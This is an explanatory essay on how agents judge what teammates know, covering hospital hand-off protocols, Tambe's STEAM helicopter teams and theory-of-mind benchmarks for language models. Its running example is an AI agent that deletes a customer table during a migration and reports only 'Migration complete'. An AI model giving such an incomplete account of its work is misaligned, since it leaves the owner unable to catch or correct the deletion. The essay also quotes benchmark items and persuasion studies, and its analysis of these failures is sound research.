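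That excuse is weaker for one of the two trials, run in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, because it did count preventable harm. Doctors there followed the I-PASS format much more closely than before, yet the rate of preventable harm was the same with it as without it. The margin of error ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, which just excludes the 30% reduction in the original study. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely, so they may catch most of what a hand-off leaves out. A poor hand-off could do more harm on an ordinary ward.

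Studies of other hand-off formats have had similar results. *Meta-Analyses of the Effects of Standardized Handoff Protocols* (Keebler, Lazzara and colleagues, 2016) combined 36 articles and found a larger improvement in the information passed on than in patients' outcomes. It also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. So there is fairly good evidence that a fixed format gets more information across, and weaker evidence that it reduces harm to patients.

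### Required fields and restatement

Two parts of I-PASS make the hand-off depend less on the sender's guess about what the receiver already knows. One is the contingency plan, which the doctor has to fill in for every patient, even one the next doctor seems to know well.

Required fields also make omissions visible. In the 2014 study, a written to-do list counted as complete only if it contained tasks or stated that there was nothing to do. Without that rule, a doctor reading a note with no tasks can't tell whether there are none or whether the writer forgot them. Suppose the owner of the mail-order firm requires every migration report to have a line for deleted tables. An agent that assumes the owner knows about "customers 2019" still has to fill in that line. If it leaves the line blank, the owner can see that something is missing, and if it writes "none", anyone can check the log and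 find that this is false.

Required fields can only prevent omissions that someone anticipated. A field for deleted tables won't help an owner whose agent has changed the administrator's password. Required fields can even make other omissions more likely. *Patient handoff protocols* reports researchers' warning that staff sometimes pass on only what the protocol requires and leave out other valuable information. An open question at the end, such as "What else did you change?", might help, but the writer would again have to judge what the reader needs.

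Restatement works by showing the sender what the receiver has understood. The incoming interns in Chicago listed the most important information for the researchers, without the outgoing interns present. Had they given the same list aloud during the hand-off, the outgoing interns could have corrected it. Doctors seldom restate a hand-off unprompted. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, every participant asked questions about the hand-off they received, but only one summed up what they had heard, and only for one patient.

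A receiver can't restate something that nobody mentioned, so restatement catches a complete omission only if the sender notices the gap. If the owner answers "Migration complete" with "Good, so all the old tables are on the new server now?", an agent that assumed the owner knew about the deletion has clear evidence that they don't. The owner can write that reply without suspecting anything, but it takes some of their time and helps only if the agent compares the summary with what it did instead of simply agreeing.

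## A teamwork program that calculated when to tell its teammates

The researchers in Chicago had to interview interns to find out what the interns thought their colleagues knew. When a computer program estimates what its teammates know, a programmer can look up the estimate. Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes one such program, STEAM, which controlled teams of simulated helicopter pilots and calculated when one pilot should tell the others something.

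### Pilots that waited for news

The helicopters flew in a simulator for military training, and each pilot was a separate program. In a typical mission, up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point and waited while one or two scouts went ahead to look at the battle position. At first, the programmers coordinated the pilots by writing a plan for each situation they could think of. One such plan had a scout tell the waiting helicopters that it had finished.

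This worked for two or three helicopters on simple missions. In larger exercises in 1995 and 1996, the pilots faced situations nobody had planned for. One scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. A commander broke off a fight and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid but didn't tell the others, so the company planned a long, unnecessary detour.

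The commander and the pilot who destroyed the vehicle each had information that the others needed. They didn't share it because their programs contained no estimate of what teammates knew, and didn't even represent fighting the enemy as something the company did together. Neither had assumed that the others already knew. The programmers could have fixed each failure to report by adding another plan, but only after it had happened once.

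### What teammates owe each other

Tambe wanted a general rule instead, and based it on Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of *joint intentions*. Their 1991 paper *Teamwork* compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but only the drivers in a convoy are doing something together.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, explain why a convoy needs more than two drivers who each intend to do their part. Suppose A is leading B home until B recognises the way. If A realises that they don't know where B lives, A has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off without B. Even if both drivers are considerate, B may pull over with car trouble, and A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

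The theory prevents this by giving each member a duty to inform the others. While two agents are jointly committed to a goal, each must pursue it unless they privately learn that it is achieved or impossible, in which case they must try to make this mutually believed. Mutual belief is another name for Stalnaker's common belief. The agents can drop the goal only once they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or pointless. This duty lets each member keep working without constantly checking on the other, because the other will tell them if they are wasting their time.

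An agent can sometimes fulfil this duty without sending a message, because the theory requires only mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues expect agents to need to communicate in most cases, but make an exception for agents who are present together when something happens. Stalnaker's two Californians in the dark, for example, already mutually believe that the lights have gone out. An agent can stay silent in such cases as long as it is right about what the others have noticed.

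The duty also covers less than an owner might expect. An agent that reports "Migration complete" satisfies the theory by telling the owner of the mail-order firm that their shared goal is achieved, even if it doesn't mention the deleted customer table. STEAM also lets its designers specify that a later task depends on certain information. Scouts, for example, report the enemy's coordinates as well as the end of their scouting, because the other pilots need the coordinates to choose their positions. But as with the required fields in a hospital hand-off, someone has to anticipate what the receiver will need.

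### The price of a message

A pilot that announced the end of every shared step would fill the radio channel and could put the team at risk in hostile territory. STEAM therefore weighs the harm a message could do against the expected harm of silence. Each pilot keeps a private record of what it has observed and a "team state" of what it assumes the whole team believes. If a fact that ends a shared step is in the private record but not in the team state, the pilot considers broadcasting it.

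Tambe calls the probability that the fact is not commonly known τ (the Greek letter tau), so the probability that the teammates already know it is 1 − τ. The team gains a benefit B from ending the step. If some members learn that it has ended later than others, the team pays a penalty C_mt, for "miscoordinated termination". A message costs C_c. If the pilot speaks, and the message arrives, the team gets B − C_c. If the pilot stays silent, the team gets B when everyone knows already and B − C_mt when they don't, which averages B − τ·C_mt. B is the same on both sides and drops out, so the pilot should speak if

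**τ · C_mt > C_c**

In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have reached a waypoint (a fixed position on the route), because the other pilots have probably seen it too and little harm results if they haven't. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen those as well, because missing one could be disastrous.

Sometimes a pilot isn't sure whether an event should end the step. A tank may be too far away to matter, and a false alarm would disrupt the team. STEAM then uses δ for the probability that the event does end the step and C_n for the nuisance of a false alarm. The pilot announces the end of the step if δ·τ·C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)·C_n. If δ is low, the pilot can instead send a weaker message warning of a possible threat.

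These symbols help to separate two explanations for an omission. A pilot may stay silent because τ is low, meaning it assumes its teammates already know, or because C_mt or δ is low, meaning it rates the fact as unimportant or possibly irrelevant. The silence looks the same from outside in either case, and both explanations can apply at once, as in the waypoint case, where τ and C_mt are both low. But a programmer can change one value at a time and see whether the pilot speaks. Nobody can do this as directly with a language model, whose estimates of what others know may not exist in this form.

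### How the rule performed

Tambe compared three versions of the four-helicopter team under six sets of conditions. The "balanced" team used the full rule, the "cautious" team always communicated, and the "reckless" team communicated only when the cost of miscoordination was high. All three teams used the same costs.

| Team | Messages | Result in the attack mission |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Rose and fell with conditions | Completed the mission under all six conditions |
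| Cautious | Usually 10 to 20 times as many as the balanced team | Completed the mission under all six conditions |
| Reckless | Fewest | Failed to complete the mission |

Under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because a pilot didn't send a message of medium importance that the others probably needed. The cautious team sent so many messages that the simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six helicopters.

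The balanced team adapted to what its members could see and hear. When the other pilots could also hear the commander's radio messages from headquarters, the team needed fewer messages of its own. In poor visibility, pilots began to announce waypoints that they would have passed silently on a clear day. This is good evidence that they had been silent because they estimated that their teammates already knew, since they spoke once that estimate changed. Similarly, if an AI agent didn't report a deletion because it assumed the owner had seen it, we would expect the agent to report it once someone corrected that assumption.

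A team that rarely communicates can also succeed by luck. In a separate mission with transport helicopters, the reckless team did well while sending only one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late at the meeting point, the reckless team failed, but the balanced team still handled the delay.

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), Pynadath and Tambe later used a smaller test to compare STEAM with a calculation of the best choice. An escort helicopter destroys an enemy radar, after which a transport can climb and fly faster. The transport may or may not see the radar destroyed. The researchers varied the probability that it would and the penalty for sending a message, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then measured how much worse each policy did than one in which the escort worked out the best choice at the moment it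 destroyed the radar.

Averaged over all combinations, always speaking lost 0.161 and never speaking lost 0.160. STEAM lost 0.063 or 0.083, depending on how large a penalty it was set to assume for miscoordination. Its main weakness was that it always made the same choice under given conditions, although the best choice also depended on how far the transport still had to fly. Pynadath and Tambe also found that STEAM tended to send too many messages when the transport was unlikely to see the event and the penalty for sending messages was high.

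Both studies mainly tested whether the rule works when the estimate is reasonable. The pilots knew when visibility was poor, and Pynadath and Tambe adjusted τ to match how much the transport could see. Neither study measured what happens when a pilot is confidently wrong about what its teammates have seen.

### A sound rule with a wrong estimate

Suppose the team loses 50 points if a teammate doesn't know a fact, and 1 point if an agent sends a message about it. Sending the message is worthwhile if τ, the chance that the teammate doesn't know, is above 2%, because τ × 50 is then more than 1. An agent that estimates τ at 1% expects to lose 0.5 points by staying silent and 1 point by sending the message, so it stays silent. If τ is actually 40%, the expected loss from silence is 20 points.

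The agent applied a sound rule correctly but made the wrong choice because its estimate of what its teammate knew was wrong. With a better estimate, the same rule would have led it to speak. Making the agent more cooperative or better at arithmetic wouldn't help, because it already aims for what is best for the team and its calculation is correct.

A larger penalty for ignorance can sometimes make up for a bad estimate. If the penalty for the teammate's ignorance is 500 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the agent speaks even though it still sees only a 1% chance that the teammate doesn't know. An agent can also allow for error in its estimate. Suppose the penalty is still 50, and the agent is 95% sure that the 1% estimate is right but sees a 5% chance that the true figure is 40%. The overall chance that the teammate doesn't know is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%, which is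 above the 2% threshold. This small doubt is enough to make the agent speak because the penalty is only 1 for an unnecessary message but can be 50 for a wrong silence.

This doesn't justify reporting everything. Each of the cautious team's messages was a small burden, but together they overwhelmed the simulation. When the reader is human, an agent deciding whether to send a message should also consider the attention it takes, since each message leaves less attention for the next.

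STEAM's estimate of τ could be badly wrong because the method assumes that all team members have the same sensors, so that anything one pilot can see is also visible to teammates in the same place. An AI agent would make a similar assumption if it treated output in its own context as visible to the owner. STEAM's designers could also add information about who receives which radio channel, but even a message that reaches a teammate may have no effect. In one of the early failures, a commander sent instructions to pilots who were busy with other tasks, and the instructions were lost.

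Tambe's published pseudo-code also makes such an error hard to correct. After a pilot decides whether to broadcast a fact, the program adds the fact to that pilot's team state, even if the pilot did not broadcast it. Pilots consider broadcasting a fact only if their team state lacks it. So a pilot that wrongly assumes its teammates saw something will record that they believe it and have no reason to consider broadcasting it again.

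### Did this happen in practice?

Kaminka and Tambe, in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), describe a failure that may have happened this way. Three helicopters were flying to a waypoint, where the two attackers were supposed to land while the scout flew on. One attacker's sensor failed, so it didn't detect the waypoint. The other attacker landed, but the first kept flying with the scout towards the enemy.

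A pilot that assumed its teammates could see whatever it could see would have had no reason to announce the waypoint, and a broken sensor makes that assumption false. But this explanation is only an inference, because Kaminka and Tambe don't attribute the silence to a low estimate of τ. In another of their examples, the scout sent a message that one attacker never received, so a helicopter can be left behind even when the sender makes no wrong assumption.

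Kaminka and Tambe have clearer evidence about the receivers. They collected dozens of similar failures in the helicopter simulator and a simulated football league, and the agents didn't notice anything wrong in any of them. Each agent took the lack of messages to mean that the others were coordinating with it. An owner who reads "Migration complete", with no mention of deleted tables, similarly assumes that nothing went wrong.

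People watching the simulation usually spotted these failures quickly, because they could see one helicopter landing while another flew on. Kaminka and Tambe gave the agents a similar ability. The attacker with the broken sensor can see that its teammate has landed, infer that the teammate must have detected the waypoint, and notice that this conflicts with its own belief. It can then accept that they have reached the waypoint or ask its teammate. This requires watching the teammate act, whereas the owner of the mail-order firm sees only the final report.

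The speaker can watch for clues too. Pynadath and Tambe's computer search of all possible policies for the escort and transport found a better one for cases where the transport was likely to see the radar's destruction. After destroying the radar, the escort waits one step to see whether the transport reacts, and sends a message only if the transport is still flying low and slowly. Similarly, an AI agent could tell its owner about the change when the owner replies with a request that makes sense only if the old table still exists.

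### Keeping private observations separate

Later researchers developed other ways for agents to reason about their teammates' beliefs. Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, had each agent track the beliefs the team as a whole might hold and how likely each was. The agents chose their joint actions using all of these possible beliefs, which kept them coordinated even when they had observed different things. An agent communicated its observations only when adding them to the team's belief would improve the team's performance.

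In STEAM, a pilot can add a private observation to its model of the team's beliefs without sending a message. In Roth and colleagues' method, an agent adds such an observation only when it communicates it, so it doesn't assume the team knows something it hasn't reported. In the database migration, the agent would not count "I deleted customers 2019" as something the owner knows until it had told the owner. The method takes extra computation while the agents are working. It also needs a model of what each agent might observe, and the simulated teams are much easier to model than an owner who may or may not have read the screen.

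An agent's threshold for speaking matters as well as its estimate of whether a teammate already knows. Ioerger's *Reasoning about Beliefs, Observability, and Information Exchange in Teamwork* (2004) proposes that, for efficiency, agents send information only when they are reasonably sure the other agent lacks it. If "reasonably sure" means more likely than not, an agent that correctly estimates a 40% chance that its teammate lacks the information would stay silent, even if the teammate's ignorance would hurt the team 50 times as much as sending a message. STEAM's rule avoids this by taking the harm from ignorance into account.

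An agent can also ask what its teammate knows, which takes some of the teammate's time but means the agent doesn't have to guess. In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023), agents represent what they and their partners believe about each other's beliefs, and can explain a plan, announce what they intend to do or ask a question.

### The limits of certainty

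Joint intentions require mutual belief, which strictly speaking agents can't always reach. Levesque and colleagues assume that they can. Halpern and Moses (1990) prove in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that messages can't create common knowledge if any of them might fail to arrive. Common knowledge is like mutual belief, except that what everyone believes must also be true.

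They illustrate this with two generals camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy might capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that it has, so A won't attack without a reply. General B replies but doesn't know whether the reply has arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. So B needs an acknowledgement of the reply, and A then needs an acknowledgement of that.

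No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan worked with a certain number of messages, the last of them from A. A attacks without knowing whether that message arrived, so B must attack even if it didn't, because a working plan never lets one general attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work with one fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, until B is supposed to attack without having heard of the plan. This holds even on a night when the messenger gets through every time, because he might have failed.

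Facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. If everyone shares a reliable clock, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) revises the definition so that common knowledge can arise in some settings where the traditional kind can't. In practice, STEAM's leader repeats its opening message if the others don't reply in time, which makes a failure less likely but still possible.

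An owner and an agent rarely need anything like common knowledge. The generals need it because either one would be defeated by attacking alone. The owner can restore a deleted table from the backup as soon as they know it is gone, whether or not the agent knows that they know. If the owner replies, the agent learns that its message arrived, and a third message would add little. The owner mostly needs the first message, which an agent following STEAM's rule may never send if its value of τ is too low.

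## Tests of whether language models track what others know

Unlike STEAM, a language model has no stored estimate of what others know that a programmer can look up, so researchers infer how it treats other people's knowledge from how it answers questions, plays games and works in groups. Most of these experiments test theory of mind. Recent models are usually right when asked directly whether a person knows a simple fact. They do much worse when nothing in the task points them to that person's knowledge, as is usually the case when an agent writes a report.

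### The false-belief test

The best-known test of theory of mind comes from child psychology. Sally puts milk in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the milk to a box. The child has to predict where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the milk. A child who answers "the box" is giving the milk's real location and ignoring what Sally believes. The story about Vicki's violin is a harder version for adults.

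Researchers soon gave stories like this to language models. Michal Kosinski found that some models did well on them, but Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues built FANToM (2023), a set of conversations in which some speakers miss part of the talk, to test whether models could track who knew what. YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *SOTOPIA-TOM* that models did worse than people on FANToM and relied on shortcuts.

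### Inferring ignorance without using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether a model that can tell what someone knows also uses this to predict and judge what they do. Each of their stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about her:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
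- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Language models drafted 3,600 stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all found sound. The stories avoid words like "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a Pringles can. The researchers tested 21 models. Guessing would score about 50% on each question.

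| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15.3% is too far below chance to come from guessing. GPT-4o usually judged people like Mary as if they had known about the problem, although it answered the awareness question correctly. The word "reasonable" is somewhat ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips turns out badly whether or not Mary knew about the mould. The behaviour question is therefore a less ambiguous test, and most models did poorly on that too.

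Gu and colleagues tried several ways to help three of the models. Advising them in the system prompt to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score from 49.5% to 62.8%, but the model could still reason from a wrong premise. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control, assuming that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box.

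Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question worked much better. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 96.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgement score reached 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. In Jiang and colleagues' study of agents' replies, timely, specific prompts also worked better than a general notice.

An agent with this weakness could correctly say that the owner of the mail-order firm hasn't heard about the deleted table, yet write a report that makes sense only to someone who has. So asking an agent what the owner knows is a poor way to find out what it considered when writing the report. The question may also lead the agent to make an estimate it never made while working, as may have happened with the interns in Chicago.

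Newer models have not consistently scored higher than older ones. GPT-5, released in 2025, got the same behaviour score as Claude 3 Opus from 2024, and o1 scored 58.8%, well below the earlier o1-preview. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a SimpleToM score of 77% for GPT-5.4. This is probably the behaviour score, because the paper's comparison counts one question per story. There seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

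Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, looked for the cause of the gap in three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of behaviour questions. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers pose and score the questions.

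Saxena and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to infer what a person will do from what the person knows, or may be able to but often fail to do so. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%, which suggests that it was capable of at least some of the inferences it had failed to make. But the improvement didn't reliably carry over from one question to another. Giving Llama an answered example from a related story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

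### Facts a character cannot know

Sally's milk has an old location and a new one, and a model can use the contrast as a hint that the question is about an outdated belief. Yang and colleagues removed this hint by giving each story a single fact that the character cannot know. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus in a park. Deep in the bushes, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The model must predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911.

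Across 500 such questions, Claude 4.5 Opus did best with 69%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 67%. GPT-5.4 scored 61%, and most other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. People scored 92%, but only two people were tested, on 50 questions. Some of the models' errors may come from story conventions. An author who mentions an injured stranger normally has someone find them, so a model that predicts what a writer would do next might choose the emergency call.

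When the researchers told models to focus on what the character knew, accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. So the models could often use the character's knowledge but didn't treat it as relevant unless told to. Reasoning for longer barely helped GPT-5, which scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly reports that models trained to reason at length before answering generally do no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without that training.

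Yang and colleagues also gave models 1,000 complete stories, half of which had a character acting on knowledge they couldn't have. GPT-5.4 accepted 93% of the sound stories but caught 27% of the flawed ones, compared with 70% for people. An agent rereading its own draft report might similarly miss unjustified assumptions about what its owner knows, though nobody has shown that the two kinds of error are related.

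### Choosing the same word as a partner

In these stories the model is an outside observer. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) made it a participant with knowledge of its own. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and try to pick the same one without communicating. In an invented example, a chef and a gardener see "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice because it relates to both professions.

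The choice changes if only the chef knows the partner's profession. The gardener has no reason to think of cooking and will probably pick "spade", so the chef should pick "spade" too. If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect both to settle on "time", a common word unrelated to either job. The instructions always state who knows what, so the players don't have to infer it.

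The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always coordinated as expected when both players knew each other's profession or only one did. Most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games in which one player knew more. They usually failed because the better-informed player chose a word related to its own profession, as though its partner knew that profession. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models nearly always failed unless prompted to consider their partner's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

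These results include the error that matters for reports, in which a player treats private knowledge as shared. But the games used only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote them and classified the reasoning errors. Its associations probably fit those words unusually well, which may account for part of its lead. The low scores when neither player knows anything depend on treating "time" as the right answer, and two reasonable people might well fail to agree on it.

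### Changing what someone believes

An agent's report is supposed to change what the owner believes, so it matters whether models can deliberately create a particular belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested this without persuasion. The model moved objects and sent characters in and out of rooms until each character believed what the instructions required. For example, to make Liam believe correctly that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model has to make sure he sees it there. To give him a false belief, it can let him see the machine, send him out and then move it.

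Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each for comparison. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people, although changing the setting, say from a hotel to a hospital, affected its results more than theirs. Every model succeeded more often at creating true beliefs than false ones. That is encouraging for reporting, because an agent that has deleted a table needs to give the user a true belief.

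Slater and colleagues also asked the models questions about matching stories, to see whether acting is harder than answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 showed no clear difference, so the gap between answering and acting is not common to all language models. However, these models had instructions specifying exactly which beliefs to create, while an agent moving a database usually has no instructions about what the database's owner should end up believing.

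Persuasion can also work without an accurate idea of what the other person knows. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which information to reveal. Sometimes the persuader knew in advance what the target knew and cared about, and sometimes it had to find out. When the target was a program that made only rational inferences, language models excelled if they had this information in advance but did worse than chance if they had to find it out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases.

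The models were better than human persuaders at persuading human targets in every condition, perhaps because of their rhetoric. A fluent report might similarly satisfy an agent's owner even if the agent never considered what the owner knew. The models' weakness with the rational program is more relevant to unreported actions, because an agent often has to ask its owner what they have seen.

### Telling teammates what they need to know

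In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put groups of agents in a simulated house, where each agent could enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. One agent might have to open a fridge that another couldn't see. The researchers checked that the agents could complete each task when they all had full information, so that failures would reflect how they handled what others didn't know. After each run, the researchers asked the agents direct questions about what the others knew.

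Juneja and colleagues built 300 tasks, half of them in a "hard" set. None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, but on average the models answered 45% of the direct questions about those tasks correctly. The researchers conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. Their results for single attempts make this conclusion less certain.

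| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered correctly | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, the seven models averaged about 19% for both answering and acting, so there was no overall gap. A gap appears only on the hard tasks, which a coding agent had generated mostly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed to complete. That selection favours tasks that are hard to carry out but not necessarily hard to answer questions about. *SimpleToM* is better evidence for a gap, because its awareness and behaviour questions are about the same stories and the researchers didn't select those stories based on model failures.

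*EnactToM* includes an audit of 40 failures. In eight, an agent did its part of the job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had found out. For example, one agent opened the fridge as planned but didn't tell the agents whose success depended on knowing it was open. In seven others, an agent sent a crucial fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess.

The fridge case closely resembles the deleted-table case because in both, an agent fails to report its own action to someone who couldn't see it. The audit doesn't establish why the agent said nothing about the fridge. It may have assumed that its teammates knew, but it may also have been saving its few messages or have stopped thinking about the fridge once the door was open.

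Agents sometimes have good reason to keep information from a particular person. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, groups of three to five agents work through 160 workplace scenarios. They may announce some facts to everyone, may share others only in private messages, and must keep others secret. In one scenario, a human resources agent has to help plan layoffs without revealing that an employee is on protected leave. A judge model scores how well agents share useful facts, ask for missing ones and protect secrets, and how quickly they do it.

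GPT-5 had the best combined score of the six models, at 62%. All six had trouble seeking information they lacked. Prompting GPT-4o to reason about what others believed raised its score from 15% to 40% and reduced serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. The combined score is low if any part of it is low, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed to share. The agents also had lists of what they could share, which an agent reporting to its owner would normally have to work out for itself.

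### When only one member of a group knows

Social psychologists have long studied groups in which each member knows something the others don't. In a hidden-profile task, the facts everyone shares suggest a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only if its members mention what they alone know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups talked much more about shared facts than about facts only one member had. These groups were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

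Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such tasks to groups of language models. In one, four agents have to choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one fact of its own:

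- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road up North Hill. The agents don't know that their information differs. On three tasks of this kind, members of human groups chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

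Li and colleagues attribute this to agents failing to consider what others might know but haven't mentioned. An agent could also easily assume that the others have read the same briefing, since it has no information to the contrary, and that mentioning a fact they already have would waste their time. Or it may keep quiet because the fact seems unimportant. For example, an agent that hasn't heard about the dam may not realize that a river just below a bridge is decisive. Telling each agent which fact it alone has would help to separate these explanations.

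The low scores reflect how the researchers selected the tasks as well as how agents communicate. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only generated tasks that GPT-4.1 agents could rarely solve without the other agents' facts. This makes sharing necessary, as intended, but also favours facts whose importance is hard to see in isolation. Simple rules for structuring the discussion improved results substantially, so agents can share such facts when the rules encourage it.

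### Checking whether the other person understands

A speaker who is unsure what the listener knows can ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and language models asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the other person had said. The researchers took 300 real conversations in which one person was teaching English, giving emotional support or asking for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own next message.

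GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain an attempt to establish common ground, such as a follow-up question or a request for clarification. In emotional support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%. People asked for clarification in 3.1%, and GPT-3.5 never did. Shaikh and colleagues write that the models appear to presume common ground. The models might also just have been answering as fast and as fully as possible, which users tend to reward.

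Shaikh and colleagues suspected that part of the cause was training on human preferences, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. They compared versions of a Mistral model before and after this training. The share of its messages with follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. After training, the model's use of all three types matched people's choices less closely, though the differences were small enough to be chance. When told to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 asked too many, with follow-ups in 42.3% of its messages. The models are from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

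Shaikh and colleagues measured things that a listener does before helping someone. An agent that has finished a task would need to check whether the owner has taken in its report, for example by asking, "Did you see that I deleted the 2019 table?" The study didn't measure how often models ask questions like that.

### Whether models are only matching patterns

Many researchers doubt that a high score on these tests shows any ability to track what others know. Models' training data includes much text about the Sally-Anne test and its variants, so they may recognise the form of the question and give the usual answer. Rocca and colleagues add that a model may make the right inference in a test and still fail to use it coherently when deciding what to do. On this view, a model could pass every false-belief test and still not tell its owner about the deleted table.

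One reply is to test models on material they could not have memorised. Rocca and colleagues used their word game, and Yang and colleagues summarised and altered human-written stories. Yang and colleagues also had models write their own answers instead of choosing between two, and the scores barely changed. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, generated thousands of new pictures of a person looking at a symbol on the floor, such as a 6 that looks like a 9 from the opposite side. GPT-4o-mini correctly reported what the person saw 82% of the time when the person and the viewer faced roughly the same way, but only 7% of the time when they faced opposite ways, because it mostly reported how the symbol looked from the viewer's side.

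High scores on familiar stories are weak evidence that a model can track what others know. New stories protect against inflated scores, but pattern matching can also cause failures. Text about mould in food usually goes on to describe someone complaining, so a model may predict that Mary will complain even if it could work out that she doesn't know about the mould. The large effect of reminders in *SimpleToM* fits this explanation. Low scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model can't track knowledge.

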